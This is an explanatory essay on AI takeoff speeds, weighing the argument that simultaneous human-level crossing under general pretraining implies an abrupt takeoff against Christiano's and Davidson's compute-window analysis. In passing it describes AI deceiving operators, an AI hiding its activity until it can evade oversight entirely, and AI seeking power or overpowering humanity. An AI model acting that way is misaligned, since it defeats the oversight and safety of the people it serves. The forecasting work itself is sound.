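# Does reaching human level in many domains at once imply an abrupt AI takeoff if compute grows smoothly?

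## The argument for an abrupt takeoff and the reply to it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Writers define its start and end differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), measures from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The dispute over computing power mostly concerns an earlier transition, from AI with large economic effects to AI that can do all human cognitive work. Some people expect that transition to be abrupt because developers now build AI with a training method that raises ability in many fields at once.

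### Compute, algorithms and general pretraining

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer gradually adjusts during training, using data, to improve the model's outputs. Researchers call the computing resources this takes "compute". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, trace the word to the era of cloud computing, as shorthand for "computational resources". The compute used in a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

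A better learning algorithm gets the same ability out of less computation, so a developer can improve a model either by buying more compute or by using it better. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) multiplies physical compute by the quality of the algorithms and calls the product effective compute. If one FLOP with the algorithms of 2025 achieves as much as ten with those of 2020, then the same physical compute gives ten times as much effective compute in 2025 as in 2020. Because the quantities are so large, people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and four are a factor of 10,000.

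General pretraining means training one large model on very broad data, such as a large share of the text on the internet, so that it improves at many tasks together. A model that learns to predict all kinds of text also learns some translation, programming and law in the same training run. In older AI, progress on a chess program did not improve a translation program, and each field had its own specialists and advanced at its own pace.

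### The argument in premises

The case for an abrupt takeoff builds on that breadth. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Under general pretraining a single input, effective compute, drives ability in many domains.
2. Many domains therefore reach human level at about the same amount of effective compute. This is a simultaneous crossing, and it happens inside a narrow compute window, the range of effective compute between AI that is somewhat useful and AI that matches human professionals.
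3. Below the window AI changes the economy little, and above it AI can do nearly all cognitive work.
4. So the change from the one world to the other is abrupt.

An image that Davidson borrows from the roboticist Hans Moravec helps explain the second premise. Human abilities form a landscape, with arithmetic and chess on low ground and science and art on the peaks, and AI is a rising tide. If the land slopes evenly, AI reaches human level in one field after another. In the argument for an abrupt takeoff, most of the land that is still dry lies at nearly the same height, so a small further rise covers almost all of it.

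The best-known argument for an abrupt takeoff comes from evolution. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a long online exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has predicted a very sudden takeoff for many years, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a smoother one. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many at a time, yet the step from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees to humans opened up an enormous number of domains. Brains that evolution had shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear plants. He concludes that there must be ways to "eat whole swaths of domains at once". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post that retells the dispute for outsiders, adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee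 to human, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument does not depend on general pretraining. In 2021 he thought the breadth of text models such as GPT-3 was shallow, and he expected the sudden gain to come when researchers found something deeper that generalises the way human thought does. Someone can accept the premises above on the evidence of pretraining alone without sharing that view, or share it and think that pretraining has little to do with the sudden gain.

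### Christiano's reply

The reply is that the window in the second premise is a range of compute, but "abrupt" in the conclusion refers to time. However narrow the window is, AI developers need time to cross it, roughly its width divided by the growth rate of effective compute. Systems partway across will be in use in the meantime.

Christiano gave the general form of this reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, making growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The most contested point in his exchange with Yudkowsky is whether these earlier systems would be that useful. If they are, they will have transformed the world before the more powerful system arrives.

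Christiano made the claim checkable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. He also predicts an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A slow takeoff would therefore include several years of growth unlike anything in modern history but still far slower than the final rate.

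The test for a slow takeoff is stricter than it looks. Suppose output grows 3% a year for three years, 30% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. It rises by about 42% over the first four years, which is not a doubling, so this takeoff counts as fast, even though the 30% year would have been major news worldwide. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

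The word "slow" is misleading here. Christiano used it for a smooth approach, and he stressed that a smooth approach brings large effects from AI earlier, because weaker systems matter more. A slow takeoff in this sense can even be faster in calendar time, as *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* points out, since AI resources at each stage help produce more AI resources at the next. Yudkowsky objects to this framing. He thinks the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on who is right, and he draws the graph so that the "slow" curve starts to climb only shortly before the "fast" one peaks, and reaches the top later.

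### A measure that does not depend on GDP

Yudkowsky thinks economic growth could stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. If so, no test based on world output would detect the danger beforehand, whatever had been happening inside the laboratories.

Davidson sets growth rates aside for a related reason. He grants that they are easy to measure, but argues that AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks limit the effect on GDP. He prefers to count the years between two milestones. At the first, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and at the second that share has reached 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so the category includes a plumber's diagnosis of faulty pipes as well as nearly all office work.

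In this definition, "readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, even if they have not done so yet. "Automate" means that the AI can perform the task and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace the people who now do it.

The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson says. One or two isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. At 20% the potential effect is large but bounded, at about $10 trillion a year, since world GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it goes to labour. Davidson also acknowledges that nobody has a good way to observe what share of tasks AI could do, and that the list of tasks in an economy changes.

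Christiano's test and Davidson's measure can therefore give different results for the same events. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves around human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its influence on the world grows. Output tracks impact, while Davidson's measure is closer to capability but also includes the supply of computing power for running the systems.

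### What "abrupt" can mean

People who agree on every date in a forecast may still disagree about whether to call it abrupt, because the word has several senses.

An abrupt takeoff can mean a jump in the level of AI ability. *Continuity assumptions*, an essay on why AI safety researchers disagree, illustrates this with a step function, a graph that jumps from one value to another without passing through the values in between. No AI of intermediate ability would ever exist. For example, an AI that is bad at deceiving its operators would never precede one that is good at it, so the operators would get no practice at catching deception.

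A steep but continuous rise can look like a sudden jump on a graph from a distance, but it differs in kind because intermediate systems exist for a while. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to its neighbours but the face is still very steep. Davidson expects a rise of this shape, with about three years between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate 100%, and AI well beyond human ability within about a year after that.

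Progress can also surprise outsiders without any change in the underlying pace. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year when it triples from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about some benchmark. In the year when it triples from 66 to 200, all of society changes. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence similarly describes two graphs of one fast takeoff. In the first, the ability of AI systems climbs quickly but smoothly for several years. People outside the AI companies experience the second, in which physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, barely departs from its usual pace for most of that time and then advances by centuries within months or less.

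Breaks in level need a further definition, because developers release models one at a time and AI therefore never improves along a perfectly unbroken line. A commenter on *Continuity assumptions* calls the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 plainly discrete. The size of the step is what matters, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures it in time. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do about everything a human mind can.) The method extrapolates past progress on some measure. If a single advance lands well above that line, its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. Computer chess had such a jump in 2007, worth a bit over five years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth 100 years or more.

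This definition excludes the first appearance of something. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, but that jump is not interesting. The definition also excludes smooth acceleration. If AI helps to improve AI and each step comes only a little faster than the last, AI Impacts does not strictly count that as a discontinuity, though it grants that people living through it might not notice the difference.

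### Three links from time to effect

Christiano's reply gets from the calendar to the economy by way of three links, and smoothness has to survive each of them.

The first relates time to compute. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of algorithm quality, FLOP per dollar, and the dollars a developer spends. If all three rise steadily, the field moves through the compute window at a steady rate. If a developer suddenly spends a hundred times more than anyone did before, the field crosses part of the window at once.

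Even if effective compute grows smoothly, ability might jump at some threshold or when someone finds a new method. *takes on takeoff* makes the general point that continuous changes in inputs such as compute or investment can produce discontinuous jumps in a downstream measure. Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue for such a jump. Christiano replies that natural selection did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, whereas AI companies will be working to make their systems useful at every stage.

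AlphaGo, which broke the trend in computer Go, shows why these two links should be considered separately. *Continuity assumptions* notes that the jump looks much less pronounced when progress is plotted against something like learning effort instead of the date. To that extent, the jump was sudden because so much effort went in at once, and skill rose more smoothly with effort than with time.

The last link in the chain is from ability to effect in the world. Sarma and colleagues' forecasting framework separates capability, deployment and societal transformation, and a system can have the first long before the others. Yudkowsky's examples concern rules and incentives. An AI that can drive a car does nothing for the economy while regulators keep it off the road. He also argues that an AI able to hide 95% of its activity from its operators would wait to act until it could hide everything, so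 a small gain in ability would completely change its behaviour. He doubts the whole chain on these grounds, and remarks that smooth conversions from input to output are not usually conversions "from technology->cognition->impact".

Christiano's argument therefore needs all three links to be reasonably smooth, while a single abrupt link can make takeoff abrupt. It might not, because a later link may smooth out a jump in an earlier one. For example, slow adoption could spread a sudden gain in ability over several years. The end of the chain also affects the speed at its beginning. According to the slides on the compute-centric view, better AI automates more tasks, which brings in more investment and speeds up work on hardware, and both of these raise effective compute.

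## How a window in compute becomes a number of years

Converting a range of compute into a length of time, as Christiano does in his reply, requires knowing how fast developers move through the range. Some short algebra shows which numbers the two sides need to defend.

### Width divided by speed

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so its logarithm is easier to work with. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the effective compute in the largest training run so far. A run of 10^25 effective FLOP has x = 25, and a run a hundred times larger has x = 27, so x rises by 1 for every OOM. Let s(x) be the speed, in OOMs a year, at which x is rising when the field has reached x. Developers need a time of dx/s(x) to cross a tiny stretch dx. Adding up the stretches from the bottom of the window, x₀, to the top, x₁, gives the crossing time:

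T = ∫ dx / s(x), from x₀ to x₁

If the speed is constant, this becomes T = (x₁ − x₀) / s, the width of the window divided by the speed. Davidson uses this form, with the average speed, as a first approximation.

If effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, or about sixteenfold, a window of 4 OOMs takes 3.3 years to cross and a window of 1 OOM takes 10 months. The rate of 1.2 is a round assumption, a little above the 1 OOM a year that the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give for the preceding decade. For the crossing to take only a month, the window would have to be a tenth of an OOM wide, which means that 26% more effective compute would be enough to get from AI of little use to AI that matches human professionals.

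Effective compute is the product of three quantities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind Davidson's summary, works through an example. With 2020 algorithms, a weaker AI takes 10^30 FLOP to train, and an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10^36. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40%, and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110% a year.

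These growth rates are instantaneous, like continuously compounded interest, so a quantity growing at 110% a year triples in a year, because e^1.1 is about 3. Dividing 1.1 by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, converts the rate to 0.48 OOMs a year, so 6 OOMs take about 13 years. Treating 110% as ordinary annual growth, which would slightly more than double the quantity each year, would give about 19 years for the same window.

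An average speed can also mislead when the speed varies. Suppose developers cross the first half of a 4-OOM window at 2 OOMs a year and the second half at 0.4. The average of the two speeds is 1.2 OOMs a year, which suggests 3.3 years, but the crossing takes six: one for the first half and five for the second. Most of the time goes into the slow stretches, so a chip shortage that slowed progress late in the window would lengthen the takeoff much more than an equally large increase in speed would shorten it.

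The formula works for any two levels of ability that each have their own training requirement. For example, the window could start at AI that openly seeks power against its operators' wishes and end at AI that could cause a catastrophe. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that the formula alone cannot handle an endpoint defined by GDP growth, or one such as "enough compute to run 10 billion AGIs", which also depends on the compute available to run AIs.

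### The spread between domains and the range within one

The compute window includes both the spread between domains and the range within each domain, from a model barely worth using to one that does the work as well as an expert. Reaching human level in many domains at once means only that the spread between domains is small. People who argue for an abrupt takeoff from general pretraining infer from this small spread that the whole window is narrow.

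Suppose AI first becomes barely useful in law, programming, translation and every other field at x = 27, and reaches expert level in all of them at x = 30. The spread between domains is then zero, but there are still 3 OOMs to cross, which takes 2.5 years at 1.2 OOMs a year. During that time AI would improve in all fields in step, going from a poor paralegal and a careless programmer to a good paralegal and a good programmer.

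More generally, if the spread between domains is D and every domain has the same range R, the window is D + R wide. With D at 2 OOMs and R at 3, the crossing takes 4.2 years at the same speed. General pretraining might cut D to zero, but that would shorten the crossing by only 1.7 years. Arguing for an abrupt takeoff from a narrow window therefore requires evidence that R is small too, and many domains crossing together is not evidence of that.

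The *Takeoff speeds report* draws an estimate of the effective FLOP gap from how ability varies with training compute between domains. It uses variation within a domain only for a low-end estimate, which fits the sum above, since D + R can never be smaller than R. The range within a domain can still be large. As Davidson notes, AI Impacts found that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and checkers, each of which is a single domain. The size of that range depends on where one starts counting, because AI passes through the range of professional players much faster than through a range that includes amateurs.

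A defender of the abrupt view can answer that most of the range within a domain does not matter. A publisher has little use for a translator that makes a serious mistake on every page, and may not care that last year's model made five. If customers start paying only in the last half OOM before expert level, AI crosses the part of R that matters in five months, even though the whole improvement took years. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that mediocre AI has little value, and simultaneous crossing does not support that assumption.

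### A model of the spread of thresholds

One model can cover both widths. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats a task as the smallest unit of work, which an AI either can or cannot do. A field like law then consists of many tasks, some easy for AI, such as finding a clause in a contract, and some hard. Each task has a threshold, the value of x at which AI can first do it. The range within law becomes the spread among the thresholds of legal tasks.

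The simplest assumption is that the thresholds of all tasks in the economy, weighted by what people earn for doing them, follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of tasks that AI can do is then

F(x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It reaches 10% at 1.28σ below the mean and 90% at 1.28σ above it, so the middle 80% of tasks span 2.56σ. The table gives the consequences at 1.2 OOMs a year.

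| σ, in OOMs | Width of the middle 80% | Time to cross it | Fastest pace, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 OOMs | 13 months | 8 percentage points a month |
| 1.0 | 2.6 OOMs | 2.1 years | 4 percentage points a month |
| 1.5 | 3.8 OOMs | 3.2 years | 2.7 percentage points a month |

Effective compute grows at the same steady rate in all three rows. The share of tasks AI can do still follows an S-curve, slow at the ends and fast in the middle, because thresholds cluster near the mean. With σ at 0.5, that share rises from a tenth to half in a little over six months. Someone who watched only this share could easily think progress had suddenly sped up.

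The variance of all thresholds is the variance between domains plus the average variance within them: σ² = σ_between² + σ_within². If both standard deviations are 1 OOM, σ is about 1.4 and the middle 80% of thresholds takes 3 years to cross. If general pretraining removed all differences between domains, so that they advanced together, σ would fall to 1 and the time to 2.1 years, a reduction of less than a third.

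A bell curve has no end, so in this model AI never quite reaches Davidson's 100% of tasks. If we use 99% instead, the stretch from 20% to 99% is 3.2σ wide. His best guess of 4 OOMs then gives a σ of about 1.3, and the range he considers plausible, 1 to 8 OOMs, gives a σ between 0.3 and 2.5. Other milestones give quite different times. Davidson thinks that AI able to give clear warning of danger would probably come after the 20% mark, and that AI able to kill everyone would probably come before the 100% mark. If the warnings come at 40% and the danger at 85%, then with a σ of 1.3 there are about 16 months between them, compared with 3.3 years for the full stretch.

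The normal distribution is used for convenience, and the real distribution may be lopsided. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about a draft of his report, Davidson describes a large hump of tasks with a tail of easier ones to its left. In the tail, AI succeeds because of special advantages such as huge amounts of data, speed and reliability, even though it is much less capable than people overall. He compares this with earlier automation. He estimates that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks workers did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, with methods that came nowhere near automating everything.

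Even when the gap is wide, AI can gain most of its abilities within a narrow range of compute. Suppose 20% of tasks are easy and the other 80% have thresholds clustered 4 OOMs higher, with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOMs. By Davidson's measure the gap is about 4 OOMs, and the takeoff takes over three years. For most of that time AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and hardly any more, and then it gains the bulk of the rest in about eight months. Two forecasters could therefore agree on both ends of the window and on the growth of compute, and still expect very different progress in the final years.

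### Davidson's toy model

Davidson's calculation starts with a deliberately simple model that leaves out any help AI gives to AI research or economic growth. He suggests reading it as the speed of takeoff if companies only used their AI for demonstrations. The model starts after what he calls "wake up", when investors and governments realize how much advanced AI could earn and begin investing more.

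He assumes that from then on, algorithmic efficiency grows at an instantaneous rate of 31% a year, doubling about every 2.2 years. The number of FLOP a dollar buys doubles about every three years at first and faster later, as research spending on hardware accumulates. World spending on AI computation also doubles about every three years. The share of the world's AI chips that developers use for the largest training run grows at 72% a year until it reaches a cap.

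The share is the important part because it rises quickly and then stops. Davidson has effective compute grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and by about 0.4 afterwards. He assumes that the rising share can contribute 1 OOM in all, so in a 4-OOM gap the other factors have to supply 3 OOMs, which takes about eight years at 0.4 OOMs a year. This arithmetic is in the footnotes to his report, published by Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for. For a 2-OOM gap, the other factors have to supply only 1 OOM, and he gets two to three years.

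So halving the width of the gap cuts the time by roughly two-thirds. The time is T = (W − f) / r, where W is the width of the gap, f is the number of OOMs that the growing share can contribute, and r is the rate at which everything else grows. This holds as long as the share has time to reach its cap. If the largest run already used as many chips as it ever could, f would be zero, and the same two gaps would take ten and five years. Because f is fixed, it covers a larger part of a narrow gap than of a wide one, so a narrow gap is crossed even faster than its width alone would suggest. This gives some support to the abrupt view.

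The toy model's eight years depend heavily on growth rates that Davidson guessed in 2023. He deliberately chose a slow rate for algorithms. At 1.2 OOMs a year, the same 4-OOM gap would take 3.3 years. His fuller simulation, which includes help from AI, gives about five years for that gap. When he ran it 10,000 times with different inputs, the median was about three years, partly because the median gap was smaller, at 3.3 OOMs.

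The slides list three cases. In the middle case, a gap of 3.5 OOMs at 1.3 OOMs a year takes about 3 years. In the aggressive case, a gap of 1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year takes half a year, and in the conservative case, a gap of 8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year takes 16 years. The uncertainties multiply, so a factor of 8 between the smallest and largest gaps and a factor of 4 between the speeds become a factor of 32 between the times.

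Davidson gives a reason to expect errors in width and speed to compound. If human-level AI is easy to develop, the gap is likely to be small, because it cannot be larger than the distance from today's systems to that level. Developers would also reach human level while still using only a small share of the world's chips, so they would have more room to speed up. The smaller the gap, then, the faster developers would tend to cross it.

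### What smooth growth guarantees

Christiano's reply relies on smooth growth in compute. If compute grows without jumps and ability is a continuous function of compute, then ability is also a continuous function of time, so it must pass through every level between its current one and any higher one it reaches. For example, if AI can do 5% of tasks today and will be able to do 90% at some later date, there will be a date in between when it can do 40%.

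Both conditions are necessary. A sudden leap in spending violates the first, and a new method that works much better than deep learning could violate the second. Astral Codex Ten describes MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, as holding that all the arguments about compute would then be irrelevant.

Even when both conditions hold, they set no minimum length for the takeoff, because a continuous curve can rise from barely useful to superhuman in any period, however short. The rate at which ability rises over time is the steepness of ability in x multiplied by the speed s. A minimum length therefore requires an upper limit on both, which means a minimum width for the window and a maximum speed. The crossing then takes at least the minimum width divided by the maximum speed. For example, a window at least 2 OOMs wide and a speed of at most 2 OOMs a year would guarantee a crossing of at least one year,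 but continuity doesn't imply either figure.

Davidson makes this point in reply to Christiano. He gives a takeoff without jumps about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year and about a 60% chance of lasting less than five years. Including jumps raises the chance of less than a year to about 25%, so most of his estimate for such a short takeoff does not depend on a jump. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold each year during the crossing, and possibly a hundredfold. A 4-OOM gap would take 5.7 years to cross at fivefold growth and 2 years at hundredfold growth, while a 1-OOM gap would take 17 months at fivefold growth and 6 months at hundredfold growth. He warns that his probabilities are not robust and that further arguments could easily change them.

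The same disagreement arises about the period after human level. The blogger Scott Alexander had found the steady progress from one GPT model to the next reassuring, and suggested one might imagine human-genius AI in the 2030s and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s. In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Davidson agrees that progress has been continuous and fairly predictable, and he does not particularly expect the trend to break. But he expects the period between expert-level AI and AI that could easily overpower humanity to be very short, because expert-level AI would speed up AI research.

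People can make more use of the intermediate systems if each stage lasts longer. A company might need a year to rearrange its work around AI, the longest that Davidson's definition of "readily" allows. Suppose it starts when AI can do 10% of cognitive tasks, and effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year. By the time the company has finished, AI can do about 32% of tasks if σ is 1.5, or about 87% if σ is 0.5.

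## How wide the window is

Davidson made the most detailed estimate of the window's width in 2023, putting it at about 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. No AI of the time came near the 20% mark, so he could not measure the width. He instead collected eight weak pieces of evidence from machine learning, biology and the organisation of work, and gave each a weight from one to five. Some concern the spread between domains, and others the range within a domain.

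### A ceiling from training requirements

The window cannot be wider than the distance from today's AI to human level. To estimate that distance, Davidson started from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses brains and evolution to predict how much computation training would take. Her median for AI that transforms the economy is 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He added one OOM because AI that can do every cognitive task should be harder to build. The largest training run when he wrote, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which left a gap of at most 12 OOMs.

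He then lowered the upper limit on the window to 9 OOMs. From papers on scaling and from trying out GPT-2 and GPT-3, he judged that even 300 times PaLM's compute would not produce a model that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* also contains a rougher calculation from revenue. The value that AI added to the economy seemed to double about every two years, and the largest training run grew by about one OOM in the same time. If the AI of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year, it could do about 1% of cognitive tasks. Getting to 20% would take a little over four more doublings, or about four more OOMs of compute. That leaves about 7.5 OOMs between the 20% mark and human level.

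A ceiling of this kind applies to the whole window and doesn't show how tasks are spread inside it. It also depends on the figure of 10^36 FLOP, which is extremely uncertain. If human level took 10^30 FLOP, PaLM would already have been within 5.5 OOMs of it, and Davidson's best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3 OOMs. At 10^38 or more, his best guess would rise to 5 or 6. People who disagree about the width of the window may therefore be disagreeing about how far away human-level AI is.

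### Language models, Go and the spread between benchmarks

GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson compared the two and guessed that, once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs, would take it to all of them. He cut the figure to 4 because DeepMind's Chinchilla researchers had since found that training smaller models on more data gets more out of the same compute.

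This comparison is mainly about the range within a domain, although language is so broad that the comparison also covers some of the spread between domains. It rests on one person's impression of two models. Davidson himself suspects that people are bad at seeing differences in intelligence between systems much less capable than themselves.

The estimate is firmer for Go, a much smaller domain. Players have Elo ratings, which predict who will win, and about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's Go program. Crossing that range therefore took four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Going from just below professional level, where a player might hope to earn something from the game, to the level of the best player took 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

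To estimate the spread between domains, Davidson relied on Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of successive GPT models' scores on a set of language benchmarks. If the scores rise in straight lines, the first benchmark passes 90% about 4 OOMs of training compute before the last one does. If they follow S-curves, the difference is about 5 OOMs, or about 4 without the benchmark for predicting the next word of a text, which is almost the task GPT models train on.

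Davidson subtracted another OOM for better scaling methods. He then added two for differences between benchmarks and paid work. People choose benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models, but paid work isn't selected this way, and much of it doesn't consist of language. His tentative answer was 5 OOMs. The adjustments are guesses, and together they are nearly as large as the width he wanted to measure.

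The *Takeoff speeds report* also compares two systems of similar size. GPT-1 learned from text and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, learned largely by playing and took about 2 × 10^23. If AI can learn some jobs from text but needs training like AlphaStar's for others, the compute required might differ by more than 4 OOMs. General pretraining could narrow this gap, because a model that has learned a lot from text may need much less practice afterwards. We can't estimate how much less from this comparison, because the two systems were trained separately from scratch.

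### Brain size and IQ

Evidence from brains suggests a much narrower window. Davidson spent a few hours looking at studies of brain volume and IQ, and concluded that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive 10% increases, so it would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He thought this would take AI from being able to do less than 20% of tasks to being able to do nearly all of them.

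A larger model also needs more training data. Following the Chinchilla result, he assumed that training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute, and the window is 2 OOMs wide. But a person with a larger brain does not live through more experience. If training compute grows only in proportion to size, the window is 1 OOM wide. Measuring the window from IQ 70 to IQ 125 halves either figure, so the lowest estimate is 0.5 OOMs.

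tickybob's LessWrong post *How wide is human level intelligence* puts the standard deviation of the number of neurons in the human cortex at 10% to 17%, depending on the source. About 95% of people would then lie within a range of 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends the pattern seen inside that range to a full order of magnitude.

Human brains differ by less than a factor of two in neuron count. Under the scaling laws of machine learning, performance improves slowly with the logarithm of size, so these laws predict tiny differences in IQ between people. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) contrasts this prediction with the large differences people show on a very wide range of tasks. Either brains gain far more from extra size than artificial networks do, or something other than size causes most of the variation. In the second case, a larger brain may partly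 be a sign of other advantages, and the 4.5 points would overstate the effect of size alone.

Evidence from brains also leaves out most of the spread between domains. People share one mental architecture, and those with higher IQs tend to be better at most kinds of intellectual work. AI has a very different profile of abilities. Davidson points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which nobody with an IQ of 45 can do in their head. Astral Codex Ten notes that the AI of the time could already write coherent essays, which many people able to hold a job cannot.

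The comparison with chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky uses to argue for a sudden gain in usefulness, has the same limitation. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allowed for another factor of three from better "software", which gives a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs. He also considered rats, whose brains are about 100 times smaller than ours, and got 4 to 6 OOMs, assuming that rats bred for the purpose could do a fifth of cognitive tasks. The answer depends on a guess about how much office work an animal could do.

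### Long tasks and partly automated jobs

Learning to do tasks that take months may take more compute than learning to do tasks that take seconds. Cotra's report defines "horizon length" as the amount of thinking a model must do before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. All else equal, if each training example takes a month of thinking instead of ten seconds, training takes over 5 orders of magnitude more compute. The difference between one second and one year is 7.5 orders of magnitude.

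This is evidence about the spread between short and long tasks, which exists within every profession as well as between professions. A lawyer answers quick questions and also runs cases that last for years. Davidson gave it a weight of only 2 out of 5, because he doubted that horizon length is a useful concept and did not know whether AI at the 20% mark would have trained on much shorter tasks than human-level AI. A model can also learn to do a long project by combining skills it learned on short ones, which takes much less extra training compute.

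Some later evidence suggests that long tasks remain harder for AI. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates Davidson's model with newer data, cites a test of research engineering by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. In that test, the best models of late 2024 matched people who worked for about four hours, but people improved much more than the models when given extra time.

The estimated window is narrower if automating part of a job is difficult in practice. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with 100 small tasks, where each job requires 90 of them. AI learns the tasks one at a time in random order, but rearranging a job around AI becomes worthwhile only when AI can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks. A typical job reaches that point when AI has learned about 89 of the 100. So AI is of almost no practical use while it learns the first 89 tasks, and then it takes over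 practically every job while it learns the last 11.

In that example the underlying abilities are as spread out as before, but the window starts later because AI becomes useful only once it has learned nearly all the tasks. The example therefore supports the premise that AI below the window has little effect. The strength of that support depends on the threshold of 80 tasks, which Davidson picked for illustration. If companies could profit from AI that did 30 of the 90, partial automation would start when AI had learned about 33 of the 100.

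### From eight pieces of evidence to 4 OOMs

The table sets out Davidson's estimates and weights, with the width that each piece of evidence mostly concerns.

| Evidence | Width it mostly concerns | Estimate, in OOMs | Weight, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for human level | Whole window | At most 12 | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | Whole window | At most 9 | 3 |
| Differences between benchmarks and types of system | Between domains | About 5; 8 plausible | 4 |
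| GPT-2 and GPT-3; Go | Within a domain | About 5 (4 from GPT, 1 from Go) | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | Within a domain | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | Within a domain | About 3 | 2 |
| Length of tasks | Between short and long tasks | Over 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Where usefulness starts | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

He rejected widths below about 2 OOMs because AI had not improved that fast with compute and would probably be much better at some tasks than others. He thought widths far above 5 OOMs were hard to reconcile with the brain data. The single figure of 4 OOMs is a compromise between two conflicting kinds of evidence.

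*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed review of the report, makes a strong objection to this compromise. The reviewer returns to Moravec's landscape, where the area of land represents the market value of each kind of work and its height represents the difficulty for AI. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest points. The human range in Go doesn't affect that difference, because only the best players earn a living at the game, while many tasks far harder for AI are ordinary paid jobs. The reviewer would discard most of the evidence about single domains and rely on the spread between benchmarks.

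The reviewer also thinks that Davidson combined the numbers wrongly. Brain size and IQ leave out AI's uneven profile, so they give only lower bounds on the window's width. Averaging lower bounds makes no sense, because the window must be at least as wide as the largest one. Some of the numbers may even need to be added together. With 4 OOMs between the easiest and hardest language tasks and another 4 for tasks that need training like AlphaStar's, the whole window could be more than 8 OOMs wide.

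The objection about averaging seems right, but discarding the range of skill within domains goes too far. Go is unusual because mediocre players earn nothing from the game. Mediocre translators, programmers and bookkeepers do get paid, so their work belongs on the landscape, at a lower height than the best work in the same field. In such fields, the window includes the range from poor to excellent.

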